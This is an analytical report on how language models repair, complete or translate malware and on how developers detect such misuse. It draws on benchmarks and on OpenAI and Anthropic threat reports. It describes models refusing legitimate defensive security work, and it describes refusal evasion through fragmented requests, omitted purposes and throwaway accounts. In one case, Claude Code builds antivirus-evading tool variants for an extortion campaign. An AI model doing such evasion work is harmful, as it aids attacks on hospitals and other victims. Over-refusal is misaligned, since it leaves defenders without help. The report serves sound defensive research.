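| A description without a keyword, plus a jailbreak | 36.2% | 56.0% |
| Malicious code to complete | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Malicious code to translate | 7.3% | 4.4% |

All eleven models refused requests that supplied code less often than requests that described it. On average, they refused 40.4% of the requests with descriptions and 11.5% of those with code. ChatGPT-4 refused 53.9% and 8.9%, respectively, and ChatGPT-3.5 refused no translations.

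These figures are out of date, as all the models date from between 2022 and the first half of 2024. The test also did not cover the classifiers and account checks that developers run alongside their models, and the researchers did not ask any model to find a fault. Completing a program with a missing function is close to repairing an unfinished one, but someone with a bug may paste in only the part that fails, which gives the model less code to recognise as malware.

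### Requests that do not name their purpose

A user can ask a model to repair a program without saying what the program is for. If models refuse mainly because of what users reveal about the purpose, requests to repair malware should succeed more often than requests to write it.

RMCBench gives this some support, since the models refused descriptions with a malicious keyword, such as "virus", about twice as often as those without. But the researchers compared different requests, not two wordings of the same request. They sorted 182 descriptions by whether any of 83 keywords appeared, so the descriptions with keywords may also have been of more obviously harmful programs. Jailbreaks from a public website lowered the refusal rates of five models but raised the average rate across all the models, perhaps because some had learned to recognise jailbreaks as a sign of bad intent.

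*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes better-controlled evidence from CIRCLE, a 2025 benchmark. CIRCLE includes openly malicious and plausibly innocent versions of requests to run code that uses up a computer's memory, processor time or disk space. Seven commercial models from OpenAI and Google refused the innocent-sounding versions substantially less often.

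One clear example comes from *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* by Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular. They wrote two requests to copy files likely to contain passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the logs. The requests differed only in their opening words, which in one case gave a malicious purpose. Three leading models refused the request with the malicious purpose and complied with the other. Security experts who disregarded the opening words thought the actions would contribute meaningfully to an attack and had limited defensive value, so the models arguably should have refused both.

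Researchers have measured the effect of a stated purpose only on requests to write or run code. It is fairly safe to infer that the same effect helps repair requests succeed.

Wording alone cannot explain the difference in refusal rates. ChatGPT-4 refused 35.3% of RMCBench's descriptions without malicious keywords but only 8.9% of the requests that came with malicious code, even though it could have learned at least as much about a program's purpose from the code as from a description.

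### Fragments that look like ordinary code

Much of the code in a malicious program would look ordinary in other software. STORM-0817's server had to accept connections and store the data it received, as a weather app's server does. A model given only this part of the code may have no reason to refuse to fix it.

In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" and that most of the activity it found consisted of otherwise innocuous ones. It reported that a Russian-speaking operator had obtained "building-block code" and had probably assembled the malware elsewhere. OpenAI was describing its own product and gave no count of requests or refusals. Some of the code was also less innocuous, such as code for extracting saved passwords from browsers, which has few lawful uses, forensics among them.

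Another 2025 benchmark, MOCHA, measured the effect of fragments more directly. It tested twenty models on malicious tasks divided into innocent-looking steps and spread over a conversation. Young and Moody report that one model's refusal rate fell by 54.1 percentage points, the largest drop in the test. Some hackers also divide tasks deliberately, but a programmer who is debugging may produce the same effect unintentionally by asking about whichever part has just failed.

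How innocent a fragment looks also depends on where it will run. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make a program start automatically. Lawful users often want this on a Windows computer, where antivirus software is likely to notice misuse. The request is uncommon for network equipment, and an attacker there would be harder to detect, so a model has much more reason to be wary of it even though the technique is the same.

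The explanation that a model sees only a fragment of the malware fits the hackers' cases better than it fits RMCBench. In most of RMCBench's completion requests, only a few lines were missing, and in the translation requests the model had the entire malicious program. The graders counted any completion as harmful, even if the added lines were innocent by themselves. This is a reasonable way to measure help, because those lines did complete a piece of malware, but it means that the models sometimes "failed" by adding a few ordinary lines to a suspicious program.

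### Permission to transform what the user already has

A model might also repair malware because its developer's rules seem to permit it. OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the first version (*Model Spec*, 2024), OpenAI exempted transformation tasks from its restrictions, so the model should not refuse to translate or otherwise rework content that a user supplied.

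OpenAI kept the exception in a major revision of its Model Spec in February 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the new rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model should not produce "restricted content", which includes dangerous information, but it may transform such content when the user provides it. The exception does not apply to sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) allows a model to transform harmful material that users supply. Users already have this material, so transforming it adds little risk compared with creating it from nothing. The model may not add further harmful material, and it should be cautious if there are clear signs of ill intent. This exception probably still applies, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not list it among the August 2026 changes to the Model Spec.

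The reasoning works well for prose but less well for code. Someone who asks for an English translation of an extremist leaflet already has the leaflet, and may be a journalist or a police officer. The owner of a broken program has most of the code but needs the model to supply the correction that makes it run. If the program is malware, that correction is new harmful material, even though it may be only one changed line, so OpenAI's own limit should rule it out.

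Translating a working program into another programming language is a harder case. A faithful translation adds no new function, but it may help the program evade antivirus software that already recognises the original. The Model Spec's reasoning relies on comparing the content before and after the change, which is a poor measure of risk when the danger comes from the new form.

OpenAI has not attributed any of its cases to this exception, so the exception's role in malware repair is only an inference. A model that has learned to help with many harmless transformations might treat a malicious repair as another one. The timing also counts against the exception as a general explanation. In May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although parts of it came from earlier training guidance. Microsoft and OpenAI had already reported that models were correcting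 state hackers' coding errors. The nine RMCBench models that OpenAI did not make were also less likely to refuse requests that supplied code than requests that described it.

Anthropic's later rules for Claude Fable 5 address the problem more directly and, on paper at least, treat writing and repairing malware alike.

### Refusal training that covers words better than code

Developers teach models to refuse partly by training them on examples of harmful requests and suitable answers. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the common public datasets of such examples are almost entirely natural language and contain no malicious code. A model trained on them may learn to refuse when someone describes a virus but not when someone pastes in its code. The researchers inferred this from the datasets and their results, and did not test it by changing a model's training.

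Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further on code, which may have made it better at programming but worse at refusing. Over the whole benchmark, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 refused 48.8% of requests, while the CodeLlama of the same size refused 30.7%. But DeepSeek-Coder, another specialised coding model, had the second-highest refusal rate of the eleven models, at 44.2%, so training on code does not always have this effect.

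Chen and colleagues also suggested that working out what code does takes up attention that a model would otherwise give to safety. As evidence, they reported that refusals became rarer as the pasted code got longer. But the percentages for the different lengths add up to 100 within each task, so they appear to be shares of all refusals, not refusal rates. Short prompts may account for most refusals only because most prompts were short.

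Young and Moody mention an unpublished test of their own that also points toward the training explanation. Thirteen coding models refused nearly all questions about harmful topics, such as how a certain kind of malware works, but complied more often when asked for the matching code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. All the requests were in plain language, so the test covered code that a model writes, not code that a user supplies.

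If a lack of suitable training examples is part of the problem, adding them should help. Training models on MOCHA's examples raised refusal rates by up to 36% on MOCHA and up to 32.4% on other tests, without making the models worse at standard programming exercises. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that missing examples were the cause, because extra training might raise refusals whatever had kept them low. Programming exercises are also a poor test of whether the models had started refusing malware researchers.

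### Later tests, with mixed results

Few researchers have followed up RMCBench's comparison. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen collections and found requests to rework supplied code mainly in RMCBench and to some extent in RedCode, another 2024 benchmark. JAWS-Bench, published in 2025, adds tests in which a model has to finish a malicious program already in its working folder.

JAWS-Bench tested seven models as coding agents, which can read and edit files as well as write answers. It reused RMCBench's descriptions as requests to agents that started with an empty folder, and the agents accepted 61% of them. When the folder held a single file of partly written malware, the average success rate was about 71%. It was about 75% when the malware was spread over several files and one function was missing.

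The results point the same way as RMCBench's, although the gap is much smaller. The tests also used different malware, and a model without safeguards had written the larger projects, so the existing code may not be the only cause. Successful attempts did not always produce usable code. In the empty folder, 27% of attempts produced code that ran from start to finish, and in the larger projects, 32% produced code that an attacker could deploy immediately.

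RedCode found the opposite. Agents rejected risky instructions more often when they were written in code than in ordinary language. Most of these tests, though, involved running dangerous operations rather than improving an existing program. A short destructive command may be easier to recognise than a sentence describing it. Putting a request in code therefore does not always make a refusal less likely, and the results for completion and translation may depend on the task as much as the format.

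Comparing refusal rates can't settle the question. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections included a standard measure of agreement between the people or programs that labelled the answers. Researchers also chose very different requests. In AdvBench, a 2023 collection that includes weapons and fraud as well as malware, well-trained models refused the plain requests almost every time.

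Evidence on models from 2026 is thinner. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 can make disguised code readable, and included some malware-like functions. Opus refused to help with readable code when the functions had no plausible innocent purpose. In a small set of repeated tests, it and the smaller model Claude Haiku refused six times out of six. That is far above ChatGPT-4's 8.9% refusal rate on RMCBench, but six attempts with unmistakable malware do not show how often a current model would fix an ambiguous bug.

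### Debugging, refactoring and detection evasion compared

Repair requests differ in how much they reveal about a program's purpose, and debugging requests reveal the least. The user can describe a symptom, such as a crash or a lost connection, that has nothing to do with what the program is for. The pasted code may be short, and if the fault is in the networking or the encryption, it may look the same in a spying tool as in a video game. Debugging requests also have by far the most lawful users of any repair request, since everyone who programs has to debug. Malware analysts sometimes debug malware too, when a damaged sample will not run on their isolated test machine.

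A user who wants a program translated has little to explain but usually has to provide much more of the code. This could make malware easier to recognise, yet the RMCBench models refused translations only about half as often as completions. One reason may be that the researchers replaced the missing code in the completion tasks with comments describing what it was supposed to do. If so, the descriptions made refusal more likely even when the models could already see malicious code. Translation also has lawful uses, such as moving a bank's old software to a language its staff can still maintain, or converting a malicious script into a language an analyst can read more easily.

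Requests for help evading detection reveal the most about a user's purpose, because the user generally has to mention the security software that the program should get past. Some users still have lawful reasons to ask. A software company may be trying to stop false alarms about its own product. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, may need a tool that gets past antivirus software to find out whether anything else catches it. But such users are far fewer than those who need a bug fixed, and many of them could prove who they are.

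Linder and colleagues propose judging requests by their technical content and ignoring their stated purpose. They rate each request on five properties: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer requires, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often lawful users make such requests. A developer can then set its own thresholds for refusal.

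Rating requests by their contribution to an attack and their frequency among lawful users works well for many evasion requests, which would rate high on the first and low on the second. Debugging requests are harder to rate. When a user asks about the last fault in an almost finished program, the model does very little of the work, but its fix could complete the program, so it is unclear whether its contribution to an attack should count as small or large. Most debugging requests would also rightly rate high for frequency among lawful users, whatever the program does.

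Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers each request in isolation and can miss an attack that someone builds from many small answers. Debugging tends to produce a series of such answers. They recommend combining the method with monitoring across conversations.

### The cost of refusing

The simplest argument for answering repair requests is that so many innocent people make them. Suppose that one debugging request in 10,000 concerns malware, and that a safeguard blocks 90% of the malicious requests and only 1% of the innocent ones. It would block about 111 innocent requests for every malicious one. The true proportions are not public, but a safeguard would have to be extremely precise to stop more hackers than ordinary programmers. Asking users what their programs are for would not help much, because hackers can lie.

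Security professionals have a stronger claim, because their work requires them to handle malicious code. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models refuse to help them. The study used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the prompts served a lawful, defensive purpose. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

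The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with Claude refusing most often (19.5%) and Llama least (6.6%). They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening (fixing weaknesses before an attacker can use them). No model refused a request to analyse logs, a task that seldom involves words associated with attacks.

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they counted answers that recommended consulting a professional or gave only generic advice. The share of flat refusals must have been lower, but for a student whose server is under attack, advice to consult a professional is not much better than a refusal.

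Language models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The researchers call the two groups semantically equivalent, but they sorted real prompts by keyword, so the groups may also have differed in substance. In a further analysis, a statistical model that used the overall meaning of a prompt to predict refusals scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of attack vocabulary and claims of authorization scored 0.572. The language models seem to have reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests rather than to the words alone.

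Models refused students who mentioned that they were defenders or had permission more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). Rewording refused prompts to leave out such claims lowered the refusal rate for these tasks to 13.7%, though some of that fall may be chance, since a model can answer differently on a second try. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them up. That distrust would be sensible, but it leaves honest defenders with no good way to explain their situation in the conversation.

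Models may therefore refuse defenders too often and repair malware for the same reason. A hacker debugging a program knows what it does and has no reason to tell the model, while an analyst trying to understand the same program will probably call it malware in the first sentence. A model that relies more on the wording of a request than on the code will too often refuse the analyst and help the hacker. Newer models may still have this problem. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, requests with a security theme led to refusals even when the code contained no malware.

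Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, who can turn to models without safeguards. This is partly right, particularly for well-organised groups. But the hackers in the threat reports had alternatives and still brought their code to ChatGPT and Gemini, presumably because they found these models better or more convenient. Refusing to help would have hindered them, even if it only slowed them down.

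Verifying security professionals outside the conversation can reduce the conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and Linder and colleagues also suggest it. By August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) listed two tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Such schemes suit penetration testers and malware analysts, who can show proof of their profession. They are less practical for the far larger number of people who want to know why their program crashes.

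## Skilled and unskilled malware developers in the reports of mid-2025

Between April and August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published cases of malware developers whose skills varied widely. Some understood Windows in depth and used a model to work faster. Others seemed unable to build a working program or fix a broken one without a model. Skill matters a lot in debugging because an experienced programmer who gets no help from a model can usually find the fault another way, while a beginner may have to give up.

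### ScopeCreep and the fake gaming tool

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer, or possibly a small group, who used ChatGPT while building Windows malware. OpenAI first published the case in a report on 5 June 2025. The name refers to the bait, a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a tool that draws an aiming mark on the screen for shooting-game players. The developer put the copy in a public code repository, where players could mistake it for the real tool.

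When a player ran it, a loader fetched more files from the attacker's server. The developer designed the malware to gain greater control of the computer, stay there unnoticed, and steal saved passwords, browser cookies and login tokens. It also sent a message to a Telegram channel whenever it infected someone new. To evade detection, it disguised the files it downloaded, ran inside a trusted program, and used a commercial tool that makes software hard to reverse-engineer.

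OpenAI judged that the developer knew the internals of Windows, the parts of the system that most programmers never need to work with. But many of the developer's requests were about routine faults. The table lists the requests OpenAI described, grouped by the kind of help involved.

| What the developer wanted | Kind of help |
|---|---|
| A fix for a web request that kept failing | Debugging |
| A fix for certificate errors on an encrypted connection | Debugging |
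| The cause of errors and crashes in the implant | Debugging |
| A fix for the code that announced new victims on Telegram | Debugging |
| A move of the C2 server to software suited to regular use | Refactoring |
| A way to make Windows' own antivirus program ignore certain files | Detection evasion, apparently with new code |
| Help compiling a component that a trusted program would load | Unclear, as the developer may have brought the code |
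| Further features, one after another | New code for an existing program |

The ScopeCreep developer therefore used ChatGPT both to debug code and to write new code. Half of the entries in the table are about debugging, but OpenAI did not count the requests, and it stressed that the developer kept asking ChatGPT to add features. It also did not report whether the model refused any requests.

Most of the debugging requests could have come from an ordinary web developer. Programmers usually move a server from test software to something sturdier before a website opens to the public, so here the move may mean that the developer was preparing for real victims. The request about antivirus software was the most suspicious.

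The developer revealed the most when asking ChatGPT for help with crashes. Each request included the implant's code and the stack trace, a list of the functions running at the moment of the crash. OpenAI wrote that this gave it a "unique insight" into the developer's tools and the C2 servers in use at the time. Developers who want a crash explained have to show the code that failed, while a request for new code can leave out the rest of the program. Even a short snippet may be valuable evidence to an investigator.

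OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the company that hosted the repository to take it down. Samples of the malware had appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products and shares the results with the security industry. OpenAI thought the malware was probably in use but found no evidence of widespread interest or distribution. It described the malware's capabilities as "not particularly novel" and believed the developer had been trying to work faster. It did not estimate how much time, if any, ChatGPT saved.

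The same report covers accounts that used infrastructure connected to two Chinese state-linked groups, Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda. Their users had ChatGPT modify scripts, help with faulty system configurations, and improve a port scanner, a program that checks which services a server offers to the network. Like the Chinese groups in Google's study, these users mostly wanted repairs to general-purpose tools. ChatGPT also wrote new code for them, including a script for guessing passwords on file servers. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

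### One small improvement per account

The ScopeCreep developer signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another, so any one account would have shown only a programmer working on a single problem.

This must have been tedious, because a new account has no record of earlier conversations and the developer presumably had to explain the program and supply the relevant code again each time. Debugging also made the method a weaker disguise, since all the crash output the developer pasted contained real parts of the same malware.

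OpenAI credited the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process", which presumably means automated monitoring of many users at once. By contrast, it had found the hacking groups in its October 2024 report after outside tips. OpenAI did not disclose what first alerted it or how it linked the accounts. Linking them was probably as important as the first alert, as some simple arithmetic shows.

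### A toy calculation: what one flag can prove

As an invented example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests for help with code like this is malicious, and that a classifier flags 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even with a classifier this accurate, only about 9% of the flagged requests would be malicious, so a flag would not mean that the user is probably a criminal.

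Now imagine a million people who each have two accounts and make one request from each. A thousand of them are developing malware.

| | Malware developers | Innocent people | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | |
| Flagged on the first account | 950 | 9,990 | About 9% |
| Flagged on both accounts | About 903 | About 100 | About 90% |

If the company looks only at each person's first account, it sees 10,940 flags, of which 950 are correct. Banning everyone with a flag would ban more than ten innocent people for every malware developer. If the company knows which accounts belong to the same person, it can pick out the people with two flags. That group includes 95% of the 950 malware developers but only 1% of the 9,990 innocent people.

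Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same result. It is easiest to use with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a request is malicious are 1 to 999. A malicious request is 95 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one (95% divided by 1%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 95. One flag makes them 95 to 999, a probability of about 9%, and two make them 9,025 to 999, or about 90%. A third would bring the probability above 99%.

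Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examined it in software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

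He concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. The same is true of the invented classifier. If it caught every malicious request instead of 95%, the chance that a flag was right would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent requests instead of 1%, the chance would rise to 49%.

### When two flags are worth less than they seem

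The 90% figure assumes that flags on a person's accounts are independent. If a false flag on one of an innocent person's accounts makes a false flag on the other more likely, the 1% chances can't be multiplied to give 1 in 10,000. For a malware developer, a correct flag on one account must not change the chance of a correct flag on the other.

In practice, false alarms tend to have causes, and the same cause can produce more than one. *Clio* (2024) gives examples from an Anthropic tool of the same name, which groups similar conversations so that staff can look for patterns. The company used it to check what its safety classifiers were getting wrong. They had flagged several groups of harmless programming questions, many about security or networking, as well as the combat statistics of creatures in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. A player who asks about one monster will probably ask about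 another, so the second flag adds almost no information about the player.

Suppose an innocent person with one false flag has a 50% chance of a second because the next question is so similar. About 5,000 innocent people would then have two flags, and the chance that someone with two flags is malicious would drop from 90% to 15%. Even if the chance of a second false flag were only 10%, the chance that the person is malicious would be about 47%. A second flag is most useful when it has a different basis from the first. For example, if a classifier flags the code on one account, finding a known attacker's server address on the other helps more than the same classifier flagging similar code there.

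The accounts must also belong to the same person. Two strangers might use the same office network or temporary email provider, and their false alarms would then look like a pattern. Investigators also have to count the conversations that raised no alarm. At a false-flag rate of 1%, an innocent programmer who has 100 conversations has a 26% chance of getting at least two flags, so two flags in 100 conversations are much weaker evidence than two flags in two.

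### Why linking the accounts matters

A system that counts flags separately for each account would have had trouble with ScopeCreep, because each account held only one conversation and could not build up a record. In the toy calculation, each of these accounts would be among almost 11,000 with a single flag, most of them belonging to innocent users. OpenAI had to connect the accounts to treat the weak signals as evidence about one developer.

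*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) discusses this weakness. Defences that follow a user over time work only if the AI developer can link the user's activity to something stable, such as an account, so a determined attacker might switch accounts. But switching takes effort, particularly if each account needs a new payment method or identity check, and it may look unusual. The paper suggests that AI developers make throwaway identities harder to obtain.

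An unusual sign-up pattern can make each flag more informative. Suppose that 1 in 100 accounts with a temporary address and only one conversation belongs to a malware developer, instead of 1 in 1,000. After a single flag, such an account would have a 49% chance of belonging to a malware developer. That would justify a closer look but not an automatic ban, since plenty of people use temporary addresses to avoid advertising.

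*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies the same problem with AI agents. It considers an attacker who can open any number of accounts and gives each a harmless-looking piece of the job. A standard monitor can miss the larger task because it judges each request using only that agent's own conversation, so the paper studies monitoring that connects activity across accounts.

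OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* lists a conversation monitor and "Actor Level Enforcement" as separate safeguards. When an identified user of a customer's service passes set thresholds of suspicious activity, OpenAI reviews the case and sends warnings before it blocks that person's access. These precautions make sense if a single flag proves as little as it does in the toy calculation.

Evidence from outside the conversations can also link accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, hackers from a North Korean campaign created four Claude accounts on 22 October 2024. The campaign targets programmers with fake job offers and coding tests that contain malware. Google and the security company Silent Push had already published some of the internet addresses the campaign used. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately,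 and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. The bans did not depend on judging whether a debugging request was innocent. But such checks only work against infrastructure that somebody has already exposed, and nobody is known to have exposed the ScopeCreep developer's infrastructure before OpenAI found the accounts.

### A novice whose toolkit grew

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), dated March but published on 23 April, describes a developer with little formal coding skill who was working on tools for remote access and for doxing (exposing someone's private information).

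One of the novice's two tools was an open-source toolkit with basic functions, which Anthropic thought the novice had probably got ready-made. With Claude's help, the novice added facial recognition and searches of the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only with special software. The other tool was a malware builder, a program that produces malware to order. It started by generating simple scripts and became a graphical application. The malware it produced was meant to get past security software and keep the attacker's access to infected machines.

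The novice used Claude to improve two existing projects, a simple toolkit and a script generator. Most of the changes Anthropic described were new features, such as facial recognition for the toolkit and a graphical interface for the generator, rather than repairs. Anthropic did not mention any particular fault that the novice asked Claude to fix, although projects that grew this much must have run into some.

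A more capable user in the same report asked Claude for something closer to pure refactoring: rewriting an open-source data-collection toolkit to make it easier to maintain. The user, whose development skills Anthropic described as sophisticated, wanted to break into internet-connected security cameras with leaked passwords. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the user's techniques had legitimate uses, and judged the case on the full context of the activity.

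Anthropic did not confirm that the novice had used the malware on anyone. It called the payloads "undetectable" but published no test results, so the word may describe what the novice wanted more than what the software achieved. The case is good evidence that a beginner could produce a much more elaborate program with Claude than without it, but weaker evidence that the program worked against real security software.

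Anthropic found the misuse in this report by combining classifiers, Clio and a method of summarising large numbers of conversations in stages. Like OpenAI with ScopeCreep, it looked for patterns in its own data.

### GTG-5004 and the ransomware shop

The August report contains Anthropic's strongest example of an unskilled developer. GTG-5004, its internal label for someone based in the UK, had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The business followed a model called ransomware-as-a-service, in which one criminal develops the malware and others pay to use it. It had three products:

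| Product | Price |
|---|---|
| The ransomware program | $400 |
| A full kit with a control panel and C2 tools | $800 |
| A tool for disguising Windows programs from antivirus software | $1,200 |

The seller claimed that the products were only for education and research, while advertising them on forums for criminals.

Anthropic's analysts judged the ransomware capable. It encrypted files on the victim's computer and on shared network drives, deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps, and used several methods to hide from security software. It could also recover from its own errors. Claude wrote the code at the seller's direction, and Anthropic traced the work through three stages. The first covered basic encryption and evasion, the second added measures to hinder analysis and file recovery, and the third added delivery methods and C2 tools.

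Most of this work was writing code from scratch, followed by repairs when something Claude had written did not work. Anthropic's full report describes GTG-5004 as apparently unable to build the complex components or troubleshoot problems without AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter account on its website, is less cautious, stating that without Claude the seller "could not implement or troubleshoot core malware components".

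The cautious version is easier to defend because, although Anthropic could see that the seller kept asking Claude to solve problems, people also ask for help with things they could do themselves. Anthropic published some of the seller's advertisements but no prompts from the case, so outsiders cannot judge how basic the questions were. It did publish simulated prompts for another case in the same report, about North Koreans working for Western technology companies under false identities, to illustrate its judgment that they too needed AI for routine debugging. One is a question about how to check whether a programming language is installed, which a competent programmer would know.

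According to Anthropic's shorter account, GTG-5004 sold the ransomware to other criminals. But Anthropic identified no buyers and reported no victims, so it is unclear how well the ransomware worked. Still, Anthropic's analysts took it seriously, and beginners had offered little like it on the criminal forums of 2023.

Anthropic banned the account and introduced new ways to detect users uploading, modifying or generating malware. These methods cover repairing existing malware as well as writing it from scratch.

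### Two hours from Claude to VirusTotal

Anthropic's August report also describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows internals well but relied heavily on Claude to turn that knowledge into code. Anthropic filed the case under "no-code malware", the same heading it used for GTG-5004, although the two had little in common beyond their reliance on Claude. Because this developer knew what the malware had to do inside Windows, they could presumably tell when Claude had got it wrong.

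Claude helped the developer build functions for stealing data and taking screenshots, a C2 channel that ran through Telegram, and checks for whether a security researcher was examining the program. The developer disguised the malware as Zoom or cryptocurrency trading software. Again, most of the work was new code, but the developer also used Claude to repair the code Claude had written, so that it would be more reliable and harder to detect.

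This case clearly resembles ScopeCreep in the developer's language, knowledge of Windows, fake applications and use of Telegram. These are common among criminals, and neither company suggested that the cases were connected. ScopeCreep's developer also worked differently, using a new ChatGPT account for every improvement, while the developer in Anthropic's case used Claude through its website, its programming interface and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

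Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code, which left little time to rewrite it by hand. This is unusually direct evidence that the model's output became a finished program.

The upload does not prove that the malware had reached a victim. People who receive suspicious files submit them to VirusTotal, as do security companies, but a developer might also do so to find out which products detect the malware. Anthropic reported submissions from Russia, the UK and Ukraine and took this as a sign of possible active use. Submissions from several countries make it less likely that the developer uploaded all the samples, although internet connections can be routed through other countries.

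Anthropic found this developer with Clio. Someone who develops malware over many conversations leaves many similar traces, which makes them easier for Clio to find than a single case of extreme misuse. The Clio paper warns that the tool is not useful for finding such rare behaviour and cannot establish what a user intends. In safety investigations, Anthropic can also drop the minimum group sizes that protect privacy in its other research and link results to accounts. Staff then review the results, since Anthropic takes no automatic action on the basis of Clio alone.

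### Changing a tool that antivirus software had caught

The clearest example of reworking existing code in Anthropic's August report comes from GTG-2002, Anthropic's name for a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. For most of the campaign, Claude Code scanned networks and collected passwords, a much larger role than fixing code.

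At one point the criminal needed an open-source tool that carries network traffic through a disguised connection. The tool has lawful uses, but Windows' built-in antivirus program could detect it. Claude Code produced altered versions that were harder to recognise and also wrote a replacement that used none of the original code. When the first attempts at evasion failed, it suggested further disguises.

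The criminal's requests for altered versions were repairs of the third kind, detection evasion, while the replacement was new code. Both had the same purpose, so it would make little sense for a safeguard to forbid one and allow the other. The criminal also revealed that purpose in the instructions that Claude Code read at the start of each session, which set out methods of attack alongside a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic later developed a classifier for this kind of activity.

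### Debugging what the model wrote

In 2023, debugging was still a barrier for people on criminal forums who could not program. By 2025, GTG-5004 could apparently describe a fault to Claude and get a fix without understanding the fault or the fix.

A beginner may ask a model for a component, run it, bring back the error message, and repeat the process for weeks. This makes the line between writing and repair less clear than in the academic tests, where researchers give the model a finished piece of somebody else's malware. In a single conversation, the original request is still in the model's context, which should make the purpose easier to recognise. If the user opens a new conversation, code that the model wrote yesterday looks the same as code from anywhere else. The ScopeCreep developer opened a new one every time, so ChatGPT may well have debugged features it had added under another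 account.

Skilled and unskilled developers also benefit differently from the same correction. The ScopeCreep developer probably saved some hours on a certificate error, while a fault in the encryption could have left GTG-5004 with no product to sell. Beginners are also less able to check the model's answer, and an error in ransomware can make files unrecoverable even if the victim pays. How much this help adds to what criminals could do with other tools is disputed.

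*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score (a correlation of 0.28). Claude had graded that skill from their prompts and tool use, so the measure is rough. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation.

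## October and November 2025: component requests, cover stories and exposed servers

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described three sets of accounts whose users had worked on malware with ChatGPT. A Russian-speaking criminal was assembling tools for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. Korean-language users wanted some of the same code and divided their projects among many accounts. Chinese-language users wrote phishing emails and worked on the connection between an implant and its C2 server.

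The table sorts their requests by kind of help. OpenAI gave no counts and often grouped drafting code with repairing it, so the division is approximate.

| Kind of help | Russian-speaking developer | Korean-language accounts | Chinese-language accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Windows code; remote streaming and simulated keyboard or mouse input | Scripts that extract passwords and cookies from browsers; cryptocurrency tools | C2 client and server; crashes caused by large messages |
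| Refactoring | Translating loader tools into other programming languages | Converting Chrome extensions to work in Safari | None clearly described |
| Detection evasion | Disguising programs from antivirus software | Obfuscating web pages | Small changes to disguise code; making traffic look ordinary |
| New code | Clipboard monitoring; sending files to Telegram | Fake verification pages | Scripts for listing and stopping running programs |
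| Refusals reported | Openly malicious requests, including exploits and keyloggers | None specific to these accounts | None specific to these accounts |

OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the users novel capabilities in any of the three cases. Its general statement about consistent refusals covers all three cases, so the Korean- and Chinese-language users may have received refusals that are not mentioned in the case studies.

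### Parts instead of a whole program

OpenAI traced the Russian-language accounts to one operator, who used proxies and short-lived rented servers. ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits and for keyloggers, which record what a victim types. The operator mostly asked for components instead, such as code that loads a program into memory or reads passwords saved in a browser, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

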